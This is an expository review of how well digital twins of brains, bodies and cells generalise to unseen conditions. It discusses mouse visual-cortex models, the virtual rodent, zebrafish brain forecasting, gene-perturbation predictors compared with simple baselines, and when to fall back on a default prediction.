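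US rules for clinical decision support software rely partly on clinicians to check its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) includes this among the criteria the FDA interprets, saying that clinicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. If a twin has millions of learned parameters, a doctor may be able to review the patient's data and the predicted outcome but not how the twin got from one to the other.

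Researchers don't often report the necessary tests. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* reports that only two of 149 studies in an earlier review, *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). These are checks of a model's code, its match with reality and its margins of error. In both studies, the researchers explained why they couldn't yet meet the full standard. The earlier review searched for the abbreviation VVUQ, so it may have missed studies that did such work under other names.

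It is also unclear how many patients' treatment already depends on twins. The National Academies reported that many researchers thought biomedical twins were not yet being used in practice to make decisions. But the FDA had already approved an insulin delivery tool based partly on a mathematical model of the body, and HeartFlow sells simulations of blood flow that help doctors assess coronary artery disease. Whether these count as twins depends on the definition, but a confident error in either could harm a patient.

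Developers can look for such errors safely by having a twin make predictions that nobody acts on. *AI-driven digital twins for bone tumors* recommends this "shadow mode" before any trial in which a twin influences treatment. Doctors treat patients as usual, and researchers later compare the twin's predictions with what happened. Withholding a prediction doesn't affect patients' care at this stage, so developers can also learn how often the twin would need to defer to a doctor. But shadow mode can only test predictions about the treatments doctors chose, not about different ones the twin would have recommended.

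## How visual-cortex twins perform on new kinds of stimuli

A sensory twin is far easier to test on unfamiliar inputs than a patient's twin. Researchers train the sensory twin on one kind of image, show the animal another kind, and compare the neurons' responses with the twin's predictions. Most of the tests described here use twins of the mouse visual cortex. These twins learn only from recordings, unlike models of the fly's visual system that start from its connectome.

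### Core and readout

A typical visual twin has a core and a readout. The core is a neural network, shared by all the recorded neurons, that converts an image or video into features such as edges at various angles. The readout has a separate set of weights for each neuron, which determine how much each feature raises or lowers that neuron's predicted response.

A neuron's response also depends on where the mouse is looking and how alert it is. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin with two extra parts to account for this. One uses pupil position to calculate which point on the screen each point on the retina faces. The other passes pupil size and running speed to the core. Removing the first lowered accuracy by 2.3 per cent and removing the second lowered it by 2.8 per cent, so most of the accuracy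 comes from the video.

At each moment, the readout takes 512 features from the neuron's position in the image and computes the response

r = exp(h · w + b),

where h is the list of features, w the neuron's weights and b a constant. The core's features have upper and lower limits, so r can't grow indefinitely on a strange video, as the output of some ReLU networks does.

### Explainable variance and recording time

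No model can predict a neuron's responses perfectly, because the neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. Researchers therefore measure how much of the explainable variance, the part that depends on the image, a model captures. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 5, of which 4 is random variation and 1 is explainable. A model that captures 0.8 of the explainable part explains 80 per cent of the explainable variance, but only 16 per cent of the total.

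Mineault and colleagues combined the results of ten studies to estimate how this share grows with the recording time t. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

share explained = σ(a log t + c),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants for each brain area. Extending the curves, they estimated that a twin would reach 80 per cent after 3 hours of recording in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, an area that processes visual signals at a later stage. One session with current electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, so V4 would require recordings over several days.

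They warn that these estimates are a best case, because the test stimuli in the ten studies generally resembled the training stimuli. Nearly all were natural photographs. A twin that reaches 80 per cent on photographs could do much worse on moving dots, and the curves don't show how much worse.

Mineault and colleagues' simulations suggest one reason why. If the core lacks a feature that a neuron responds to, the whole curve is lower:

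share explained = R² σ(a log t + b log R² + c),

where R² is the largest share that the core's features could explain with unlimited recording. If R² is 0.6, the twin can never explain more than 60 per cent, however long researchers record that neuron. A core trained on photographs may have nearly all the features needed for photographs but lack some that matter for other stimuli. More hours of photographs might not add them, and tests on photographs would not reveal the gap.

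A core also needs far more data than a readout. In the mouse data that Mineault and colleagues analysed, the constant for how fast accuracy improves with data was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. But researchers can train one core on recordings from many animals, whereas every neuron needs its own readout.

### One core for many mice

Wang and colleagues recorded about 66,000 neurons across six visual areas in eight mice while the mice watched natural videos, for more than 900 minutes in total. They trained a single core on all the data, then froze it and transferred it to four new mice, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons each. For each new mouse, they fitted only the readout and the parts for eye position and alertness, using between 4 and 76 minutes of natural video. For comparison, they trained individual models from scratch, including the core, on the same data from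 the same mouse.

They then tested both kinds of model on new natural videos and on five kinds of stimulus that had played no part in training, either for the shared core or for the new mice. They scored each neuron by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, both averaged over repeated showings, and divided it by the best correlation that a perfect model could achieve:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max.

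For the neuron in the earlier example, averaging over ten showings reduces the random variance from 4 to 0.4. The best possible correlation is then √(1/1.4), or about 0.85, so a measured correlation of 0.55 gives a normalised score of 0.65.

| Test stimulus | What appears on the screen | Median score across neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Natural videos | New clips of the familiar kind | Above 0.65 in all four mice with under 30 minutes of training video; individual models needed over 60 minutes |
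| Drifting Gabors | Striped patches with soft edges and moving stripes | Above 0.55 with 16 minutes; individual models needed over an hour |
| Natural images | Still photographs | Higher than for individual models |
| Flashing dots | Soft black or white spots in random places | Higher than for individual models |
| Directional pink noise | A random texture that moves in one direction | Higher than for individual models |
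| Random dot kinematograms | Many dots, with half or all of them moving in a common pattern | Higher than for individual models |

The shared core improved predictions for every new kind of stimulus as well as for natural video. This is good evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, since the extra natural video might have helped only with natural video.

The twins' predictions still leave much of the explainable variance unaccounted for. The square of a normalised correlation is the largest share of that variance the predictions could explain, so a score of 0.65 means at most 42 per cent and 0.55 means at most 30 per cent. A twin would need a score of at least 0.89 to reach the 80 per cent in the roadmap's estimates.

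The tests also changed only the stimuli. A photograph resembles a paused video, and natural videos contain plenty of edges and movement, so the core had probably learned many of the features it needed. As in training, the mice had their heads fixed in front of a screen and could only watch or run on a treadmill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only such passive viewing, so these tests don't include a concept shift like the one between a hungry and a well-fed mouse.

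### Recovering what each neuron responds to

Neuroscientists often use simple stimuli to find out what a neuron responds to most strongly. Wang and colleagues tested whether a twin trained on natural video could replace these experiments. They showed moving pink noise and flashing dots to three more mice, recorded about 30,000 of their neurons, and gave the same stimuli to the mice's twins.

The index of orientation selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every angle and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Among neurons that scored above 0.5 in the twin, the twin's estimate of the best orientation typically differed from the real one by 4 degrees. With a cut-off of 0.3, the typical difference was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by 45 degrees on average, so both estimates are much more accurate than chance. For neurons with strong spatial selectivity in the twin,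 its estimate of their preferred position on the screen was typically off by about 2 degrees of the visual field, and the dots were several times wider than that.

These figures apply to a minority of the neurons. Only 11 per cent passed the higher cut-off for orientation and 43 per cent the lower one, and fewer than half showed strong spatial selectivity in response to the flashing dots. The selection is reasonable, because a neuron that responds almost equally to every angle has no clear best orientation. Wang and colleagues selected the neurons by the twin's own output, so other researchers could apply the same cut-off without recording any responses to pink noise. In that limited sense, the twin's output indicates which of its estimates are more reliable. But the index measures how selective a neuron appears to be, not how unfamiliar the stimulus is, and the twin could wrongly predict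 strong selectivity.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an accurate and validated twin can replace such experiments and free up recording time. This is plausible for experiments on orientation in strongly selective neurons, where they have compared the twin with real mice. The twin's success with pink noise is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the twin would be accurate for a stimulus nobody has tested.

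### How far accuracy falls

A public competition gives a clearer comparison between familiar and new stimuli. *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition* (Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) describes this competition, in which 22 teams predicted the responses of V1 neurons in five mice. For these mice, the teams had only recordings made during natural videos. The main track tested the models on new natural videos, and a bonus track tested them on the five kinds of new stimulus that Wang and colleagues used. The winning models improved on the earlier state of the art both within the training distribution, by 50 per cent on natural videos, and outside it, by 70 per cent on the new stimuli.

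Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, later beat the winners on both tracks. They trained their largest collection of models on 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with over 2.3 million neurons, and trained small models on the competition data alone. The table compares the competition winner with two of their ensembles. The scores are correlations on single showings, without correction for the neurons' random variation, so they are much lower than the normalised scores above.

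| Model | Natural videos | New stimuli | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, 2023 | 0.291 | 0.221 | 24% |
| Small OmniMouse ensemble, competition data only | 0.332 | 0.296 | 11% |
| Large OmniMouse ensemble, core trained on many more mice | 0.327 | 0.288 | 12% |

The "new" stimuli may not have been entirely new to these models. The large model's training data included drifting Gabors, moving noise and dots shown to other mice. The competition organisers had also released recordings of all five kinds of stimulus from five further mice, so even a model trained only on competition data could have learned from them. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they excluded such stimuli from training.

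On average, accuracy fell only moderately, but the average could hide a collapse on one kind of stimulus. The small ensemble, which scored 0.296 overall, may have done about equally well on all five kinds, or it may have scored 0.35 on four and only 0.08 on the fifth. Neurons may also respond more erratically to some stimuli than to others, which would lower the uncorrected score even for a perfect model.

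These results don't show whether accuracy declines slowly or suddenly as stimuli become less familiar, because nobody can say how far each of the five kinds is from natural video. Researchers could find out by changing a stimulus in steps, for example by replacing more and more of a film clip with noise, much as Lohn increased the blur in photographs. If accuracy dropped sharply at one step, they would know roughly where to stop trusting the twin.

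More data of the same kind may help less and less. Willeke and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving with more recording sessions, but enlarging a model beyond 80 million parameters hardly helped. They suspect that the stimuli in their dataset were not diverse enough, even though the dataset is one of the largest of its kind.

### Similar predictions from different processing

A twin can predict responses well without processing the image as the brain does. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined this in the published version of Wang and colleagues' model. They showed the model moving stripes, lines and dots, recorded the activity at each stage of the network, and compared this activity with existing recordings from the mouse retina and V1.

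The researchers examined whether activity separated the different stimuli, how units with similar responses grouped together, and how activity developed over time. They also averaged four standard measures of similarity between the model and the brain. The part of the core that retains information over time was most like V1, with an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the model's final output and 0.21 to 0.32 for the earlier layers.

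The early layers didn't resemble the retina either. Retinal activity followed a different course for each stimulus, but activity in the late layers of this first stage mostly just grew stronger, whatever the stimulus. In the readout, units fell into separate clusters, with nearly identical responses within each cluster, whereas responses in V1 vary smoothly from neuron to neuron. The final output combined these clusters into a smooth range like V1's, but too many of its simulated neurons responded only briefly.

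Bertram and colleagues therefore call the model only a "partial digital twin". It predicts the responses to an input reasonably well, but the activity leading to those predictions develops differently from activity in the mouse's visual system. They suggest adding feedback over time to the early layers and limiting the number of separate features in the readout.

In a companion study, *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) traced one of the differences to a technical flaw. A group of units in the model's early layers responded strongly to every stimulus, which no neurons in the retina do. Most of the effect came from padding, the filler values a network adds around an image so it can process the edges. When the researchers sampled only units from the centre, the group disappeared. The flaw is present whenever the model runs, but users who look only at the predicted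 responses would have no reason to suspect it.

Bertram and colleagues argue that a twin's internal resemblance to the brain matters when researchers use the twin to explain how the brain works or to predict what happens when they interfere with it. If a twin has no counterpart to a certain retinal cell, researchers can't reliably use it to simulate the loss of that cell. The resemblance may not matter to someone who wants only accurate predictions, because the model's later stages could compensate for an unrealistic early stage, and Bertram and colleagues agree that a model can predict accurately without resembling the brain internally.

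The studies also don't measure how accurately the model predicts responses to the moving lines and dots. The comparison recordings came from other mice, so the model's neurons could not be matched one by one to the recorded neurons. The stimuli also produced activity patterns in the model similar to those for natural videos, which suggests that they were not a severe test of unfamiliar input.

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared eight twins with each other instead of comparing one twin with the brain. They trained all eight with the same objective on the same V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The models differed only in the network that processes each video frame. The researchers then froze the models and trained simple classifiers on their internal features to identify the orientation, contrast or motion of artificial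 stimuli.

Two of the models predicted neural activity almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Their features were also equally useful for detecting a faint target. But a classifier correctly identified the orientation of stripes 77.6 per cent of the time using the first model's features and only 61.4 per cent using the second's. Guessing among the eight possible orientations would have scored 12.5 per cent. A researcher who compared only the prediction scores would miss this difference between the models.

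Lima and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate twins can fail on different kinds of stimulus. Their results make this plausible but do not demonstrate it, because they tested only what a classifier could extract from the twins' features. They propose, as future work, comparing the twins' predicted responses to the stripes with those of real mice. Across all eight models, better prediction of neural activity generally went with better classification of orientation and contrast, so the usual accuracy score is still somewhat useful as a guide.

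### Predictions without a margin of error

Wang and colleagues' model predicts a single response for each neuron at each moment, without estimating the prediction's uncertainty. Its training objective comes from the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so one could calculate a standard deviation for each prediction, such as 2 for a predicted count of 4. But the standard deviation would be the same for every stimulus with that predicted count, whether it was a film clip or a pattern unlike anything in the training data.

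Some twins predict a range of responses rather than a single value. Willeke and colleagues compared OmniMouse with a model that outputs a probability distribution for each neuron, based on the video and an estimate of the brain's current state. If the model learned how much a neuron's responses vary from natural video alone, its distribution for a new stimulus could still be too narrow or centred on the wrong value.

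A more direct way to detect unfamiliar stimuli is to measure how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, and the researchers already have ensembles. Averaging five small OmniMouse networks raised the score on new stimuli from 0.256 to 0.296, but the published scores use only the average. Disagreement may be no more reliable here than in the image classifiers that Li and colleagues studied. Since each mouse in the competition saw the test stimuli ten times, researchers could check whether the networks disagree most about the stimuli they predict worst.

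The lack of a warning matters less when a researcher chooses the stimulus. Someone who shows a twin random dots knows that it was trained on natural video and can treat the result with caution. But researchers also use twins to design stimuli, for instance by having a computer search for the image that most excites a particular neuron. Because the search selects for high predictions, correct or not, it can favour images for which the twin's prediction is far too high. Researchers usually guard against this by showing the resulting image to the real mouse.

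Researchers can't use that safeguard for one of the most valuable twins. In the MICrONS project, they recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then cut a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex into thin slices to map the connections. Wang and colleagues built a twin of this mouse. Its median scores on natural videos ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 without the shared core and from 0.58 to 0.76 with it. They present the twin as a way to continue experiments on neurons that no longer exist. If it makes a surprising prediction about a new stimulus, researchers can test similar neurons in another mouse, but a mismatch could mean either that the twin was wrong or that the two mice were different.

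## How models of whole brains, bodies and cells perform on unseen conditions

Researchers can check a visual-cortex twin one stimulus at a time. A model of a whole brain or a moving body is harder to judge, because even a good model's predictions may diverge from the real animal.

### Weather, climate and virtual beavers

The most direct test of an embodied twin is to record a real animal, recreate its situation in the simulator and have the twin predict what happens next. Researchers can then measure the typical error in the predicted limb positions or neural activity. Mineault and colleagues point out that even a good model can do badly on this test because of the simulator errors and possible chaos described earlier.

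Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If a small initial error δ₀ grows exponentially at a rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose the error in a simulated rat doubles every 100 milliseconds and starts at a thousandth of the tolerable level. It reaches that level after about ten doublings, or one second. If researchers measured the rat's starting state a thousand times more precisely, the simulation would stay within the tolerable level for only about one more second.

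Forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day next year, but they can predict that summer will be warmer than winter. Mineault and colleagues suggest judging twins in both ways. Over short periods, a twin should predict what the animal actually does. Over longer periods, it should reproduce what they call the "neural climate", meaning the overall statistics of the animal's activity. One measure they mention is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

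D = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i).

If a rat spends 60 per cent of its time resting, 30 per cent walking and 10 per cent grooming, and its twin spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent, then D is about 0.04. A perfect match gives 0. If the twin never grooms, D is infinite.

A twin can score well on such a measure and still make serious errors, because the totals don't record the circumstances in which each behavior occurs. A twin that groomed in front of a cat and froze in an empty cage could have the right totals. Researchers therefore also need to compare the twin with real animals in particular situations, including unfamiliar ones.

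The embodied Turing test does this. In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. In the embodied version, a judge watches a virtual animal, such as the virtual beaver mentioned earlier, and decides whether it behaves like a real one. Mineault and colleagues think it important that the judge sees the animal in a range of environments, including some not used in training. Because human judges are slow, the researchers suggest training automatic judges on the decisions of people or of animals of the same species. They warn, however, that optimising a twin for an automatic judge's approval may produce one that exploits the judge's weaknesses.

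They would also test how a twin learns, such as whether practising one task helps or disrupts another. A twin could imitate an experienced rat perfectly for a minute and still fail this test because its experiences don't change its later behaviour.

### The virtual rodent

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) describe one of the most advanced virtual animals in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. They recorded the movements of freely moving rats and built a realistic model of a rat's body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to make the virtual rat move like the real ones.

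Aldarondo and colleagues then compared activity inside the network with recordings from the sensorimotor striatum and the motor cortex, two brain regions that help control movement. The network's activity predicted the real neurons' activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did. The researchers interpret this as evidence that both regions compute inverse dynamics, the forces needed to produce a desired movement.

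*Author Correction* (2025) reports that an error in the software used to extract signals from the neural recordings had wrongly excluded many neurons. Fixing the error raised the number of usable neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions stayed the same. The resemblance between the network's internal activity and that of a rat's brain is impressive because the network learned to imitate movement, a task that did not require this resemblance.

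The network's internal activity also varied from moment to moment, and the pattern of this variation predicted how neural activity varied across behaviours. According to Aldarondo and colleagues, this variation made the virtual rat more robust in a way that fits the minimal intervention principle, under which a controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with its task. This is useful for graceful failure because a controller that ignores a slightly misplaced paw but corrects a loss of balance is less likely to turn a small error into a fall.

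Imitation is a limited test of behaviour in new conditions, even when the movements are new. A network needs real motor skill to find the forces that reproduce an unfamiliar jump, but a real rat has already decided to jump. The network doesn't have to work out whether a rat in an unfamiliar place would jump, sniff or freeze, which is a large part of what the embodied Turing test examines. The comparison with neurons has a similar limit, since it requires recordings from a real rat doing the same thing. The virtual rodent therefore provides good evidence that a network can learn brain-like control of a body, but little evidence of how a virtual rat would behave in a situation that nobody has recorded.

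### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record nearly the whole brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of brain forecasting built from one such recording. The recording covers 71,721 neurons in a single six-day-old fish, imaged every 0.9 seconds for about two hours as it experienced nine conditions. The fish's head was fixed above a screen, and electrodes on its tail detected its attempts to swim.

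| Condition | What the fish saw |
|---|---|
| Gain | Stripes that drifted forward and moved back when it swam, by an amount that changed every 30 seconds |
| Dots | Dots that flickered or moved together |
| Flash | Light and darkness, alternating every 30 seconds |
| Taxis | Light or darkness on the left and right separately, in changing combinations |
| Turning | Stripes that moved forward, left, right or backward |
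| Position | A brief forward movement of stripes, a pause, then steady movement |
| Open loop | Stripes that drifted forward whatever the fish did |
| Rotation | Stripes that rotated in either direction |
| Dark | Nothing |

Lueckmann and colleagues kept the taxis condition out of training. They split each of the other eight conditions into 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for choosing between versions of a model and 20 per cent for testing. Each model receives either the last 4 images (about four seconds) or the last 256 (nearly four minutes) and predicts every neuron's activity for the next 32 steps (about half a minute). The score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and recorded activity.

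The models were compared with two simple baselines. The mean baseline predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The stimulus baseline predicts that each neuron will respond as it did, on average, at the same point in earlier repetitions of the same stimulus.

Most models beat these baselines on average in the eight familiar conditions. But when the models received only four images, just 53 of 120 test runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the half-minute. Models that received nearly four minutes of activity did better at that point, and the stimulus baseline was no longer competitive.

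In the taxis condition, the stimulus baseline has no earlier responses to look up. The best model for predicting one step ahead was a U-Net, a network that processes video of the whole brain instead of a separate signal for each neuron. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues report that the U-Net, given four images, had an error about 8 percentage points lower than the best rival's in familiar conditions and about 6 points lower in taxis. Further ahead, it had no advantage in taxis. Much of its skill in predicting the next second therefore carried over to a new stimulus, but the next second is the easiest to predict. The microscope measures calcium, which changes more slowly than the electrical signals of neurons, so one image usually resembles the next.

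TiDE, another of the models, did poorly in taxis because of how it handles the stimulus. Unlike the U-Net, it receives a description of the stimulus, which could help in familiar conditions. Lueckmann and colleagues gave each condition its own set of inputs. For taxis, these are the brightness on the left, the brightness on the right and a number that indicates the condition. All three were zero throughout training, so TiDE had no data to learn their effect from. In the test, they took other values and disrupted the forecast.

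A simple program could have detected this failure by checking for nonzero values in inputs that were always zero in training. It could then have switched to a model that ignores the stimulus. The learned detectors discussed earlier are needed only when the unfamiliar part of an input is harder to isolate.

AI systems have since improved the scores. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes ERA, a system that writes, tests and rewrites prediction programs. One of its programs beat every model in the original comparison at every step except the first, where a second ERA program did best. Each trained in under two hours on a single modest graphics processor, while the U-Net had needed 36 hours on 16 powerful ones. *Aster* (2026) reports that another automated system matched the U-Net's one-step error of 0.0182 with 190 times less computing power.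 But a program that an AI system has selected for its score on familiar conditions isn't necessarily better on a new one.

The score can also favour unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a neuron is active at random 30 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.3. A model that correctly simulates the neuron, with random activity 30 per cent of the time, scores worse, because it is wrong whenever one is active and the other is silent, which gives an average error of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Lueckmann and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding measures of how realistic the predicted activity is, as well as forecasts that include their own uncertainty. They also note that nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so it is unclear how much models can still improve.

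### From one fish to another

A fish the model wasn't trained on is also an unseen condition. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on their zebrafish to be less accurate on others, because zebrafish brains are not wired identically.

Immer and colleagues tested whether data from other fish could improve the video model. They trained it first on two or eight additional fish and then on the original one. Its error was 0.0259 in both cases, slightly worse than the 0.0257 it reached without the other fish. Adding about 14 per cent more data from the original fish lowered the error to 0.0253. The researchers suspect that the recordings differed too much between fish, for example in signal strength and noise, for the extra data to help.

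In the visual-cortex results, by contrast, a shared core trained on several mice improved predictions for new ones. This may be partly because each new mouse got its own readout, which could absorb some of the differences between animals, while the video model had to adjust a single network to a new fish. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) similarly reports that models fitted to single individuals did poorly on out-of-distribution data, unlike models that combined information from several.

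### Predicting what a gene does

There are many more unseen conditions to test in cells. Researchers can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million possible pairs, so laboratories can test only a small fraction of the combinations. Developers have trained deep networks to predict the effects of the rest. Some are foundation models, which first learn from millions of unaltered cells, much as language models first learn from large amounts of text.

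Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such networks with very simple rules. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), and two were GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a simple component that converted their output into gene activity. They also asked the developers of all seven networks to review their code.

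The first test used a dataset in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells called K562. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline uses no pairs at all. It assumes that the effects of genes A and B simply add up:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y_A and y_B are the activity levels measured after changing each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale, and y₀ is the level in unaltered control cells. If a third gene has a level of 2 in control cells, 3 after a change to A and 2.5 after a change to B, the prediction for both changes together is 3.5.

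All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this formula. None identified the pairs with surprising combined effects, which the formula can't predict by design, any better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and correct predictions of this were even rarer. For most genes, the predictions of three networks hardly changed from one pair to another. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in image networks, although the cause may be different.

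The second test concerned single genes that the networks had never seen altered. It used three more datasets, two of them from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of cells from the retina. One baseline predicted the average result over all the altered genes in the training data, whichever gene was altered in the test. Another was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

in which G describes the genes whose activity is measured, P describes the altered genes, W links the two, and b is the average. None of the networks that could make such predictions consistently beat the average or the linear model.

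Another linear model, which took its description of the altered genes from experiments on the other cell line, consistently beat all the other approaches. Learning from experiments that change genes was therefore much more useful than learning from millions of unaltered cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, which they chose because the developers of three leading networks had used them.

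Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep networks. Viñas Torné and colleagues tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets in *Systema* and found that simple averages did about as well.

### The dispute over scores

Supporters of deep networks reply that the usual scores make averages look better than they are. One common score, Pearson delta, is the correlation across all genes between the predicted and measured changes in expression relative to control cells. Altered cells often differ from control cells in similar ways, whichever gene was altered. These shared differences inflate the score, according to slides from EMBL (2025), the European laboratory where Huber works.

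For example, suppose each gene's change is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, one shared by all alterations with a variance of 4 and one specific to the alteration with a variance of 1. A prediction that contains only the shared part has a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89, with the true result. This correlation is high even though the prediction contains no information about which gene was altered.

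In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues used 14 datasets to test whether each of 13 scores could clearly separate a very good prediction from an uninformative one. Common scores, including mean squared error and Pearson delta, often could not. On the scores that passed, deep networks beat the averages and the linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive formula.

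The choice of score also affects training. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that networks learn to give similar predictions for every alteration because the genes that respond are diluted among the many that don't. If only 20 of 10,000 measured genes respond, a network can mispredict those 20 with little effect on its average error. Giving the responsive genes more weight in training improved the predictions.

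This criticism is fair for some comparisons, but a network with a larger error than an average used as the prediction is still less accurate at predicting expression levels, even if it contains more information about individual genes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unresolved and advises choosing scores to suit the intended use.

### The models of 2026

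Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested over 600 models and found that how well a model predicts depends mostly on the information it has about each gene. On the dataset of gene pairs, they also saw no clear benefit from foundation models. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four cell lines, some models clearly beat the plain average. The best models used databases of which genes and proteins interact. For a gene nobody had altered, the method found the most similar genes in the database and averaged their measured effects. In K562 cells, this closed 77 per cent of the gap between the plain average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. More complex networks that started from the same information did no better.

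Drug responses were harder to predict. When Cole and colleagues used models to predict the size of each gene's response to an unfamiliar drug, none convincingly beat the uninformative baselines, though some did when the task was only to identify which genes would respond.

Other results from 2026 still favour simple methods. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.076 for GEARS and 0.267 for a baseline that predicts the training average, on one large dataset. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports the result in its title on four datasets, for the related task of predicting how an unseen group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

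*OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful test of performance under increasingly unfamiliar conditions. It compares a fairly simple network, also called OCCAM, with four recent deep models. On pairs of altered genes, the network had an average error of 0.01225, compared with 0.01465 for the additive formula, although it had trained only on single genes. When it had seen both the altered gene and the cell line in training, but never together, its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured changes, compared with 0.23 for a baseline that copied the gene's effect from other cell lines.

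The ranking changed in cell lines absent from training, where copying an alteration's effect from other lines gave a higher correlation than any of the five models. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared eleven methods with much the same result, because most alterations had similar effects in different lines.

The hardest test used a cell line (H1 human embryonic stem cells) and a measurement method that were both new to the models. The five models' average errors in predicting gene activity ranged from 0.142 to 0.200. These were 10 to 15 times the error of 0.0137 from simply predicting the average control cell, as if altering a gene had no effect.

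### When to fall back on the average

Forecasters often express such comparisons as a skill score,

S = 1 − E_model/E_default,

where E is the average error. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means that the model is no better than the default, and a negative score means that the default is better. For OCCAM, S is 0.16 on gene pairs, with the additive formula as the default, and about −9.4 on H1 cells, with the average control cell as the default. A system that had switched to the control average for H1 would have reduced its error in predicted gene activity by about 90 per cent.

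Such a switch would not have needed a sophisticated detector, because researchers know which cells and measurement method they are using. A program could automatically use the default for any cell line in which nobody has tested the model. It could also blend the two predictions, as TrustMix does.

The control average is accurate because most genes hardly respond, but it gives the same prediction for every alteration, so it can't help a biologist decide which gene to alter. OCCAM was still somewhat useful for that decision in H1 cells. Bendidi and colleagues ranked the 80 measured responses by their similarity to each of OCCAM's predictions and scored the position of the correct one. OCCAM scored 0.644, compared with 0.569 for copying effects from other cell lines and 0.5 for chance. A biologist could reasonably default to the control average for predicting activity levels and to OCCAM for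 a rough ranking of candidates.

Nobody can calculate S in advance for a truly new condition, because E_model depends on results that don't exist yet. A laboratory could alter a small random sample of the genes in the new cell line, compare the model's and the default's predictions with the results, and use the model for the remaining genes only if it did better. This requires far fewer experiments than testing every gene.

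## Whether wiring diagrams, richer data and interventions improve generalisation

Developers can try to build a model that copes with more new conditions, instead of switching to a default when it fails. Mineault and colleagues write that several groups have found that models generalise more robustly when they are more constrained, for example by training on more varied data or by being required to agree with a connectome. They also suggest, more tentatively, that models of cause and effect could stay valid over a wider range of conditions.

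Constraints can help because many models may fit the same recordings equally well but make different predictions for a new condition. A constraint that rules out some of the wrong models makes the chosen one more likely to predict that condition correctly.

### When the wiring is enough

Mineault and colleagues cite a theoretical study for their connectome example, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025). Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used an artificial network, the teacher, in place of a brain. A second network, the student, received the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

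In a simple network of this kind, the state x_i of neuron i changes over time according to

τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(g_j x_j + b_j).

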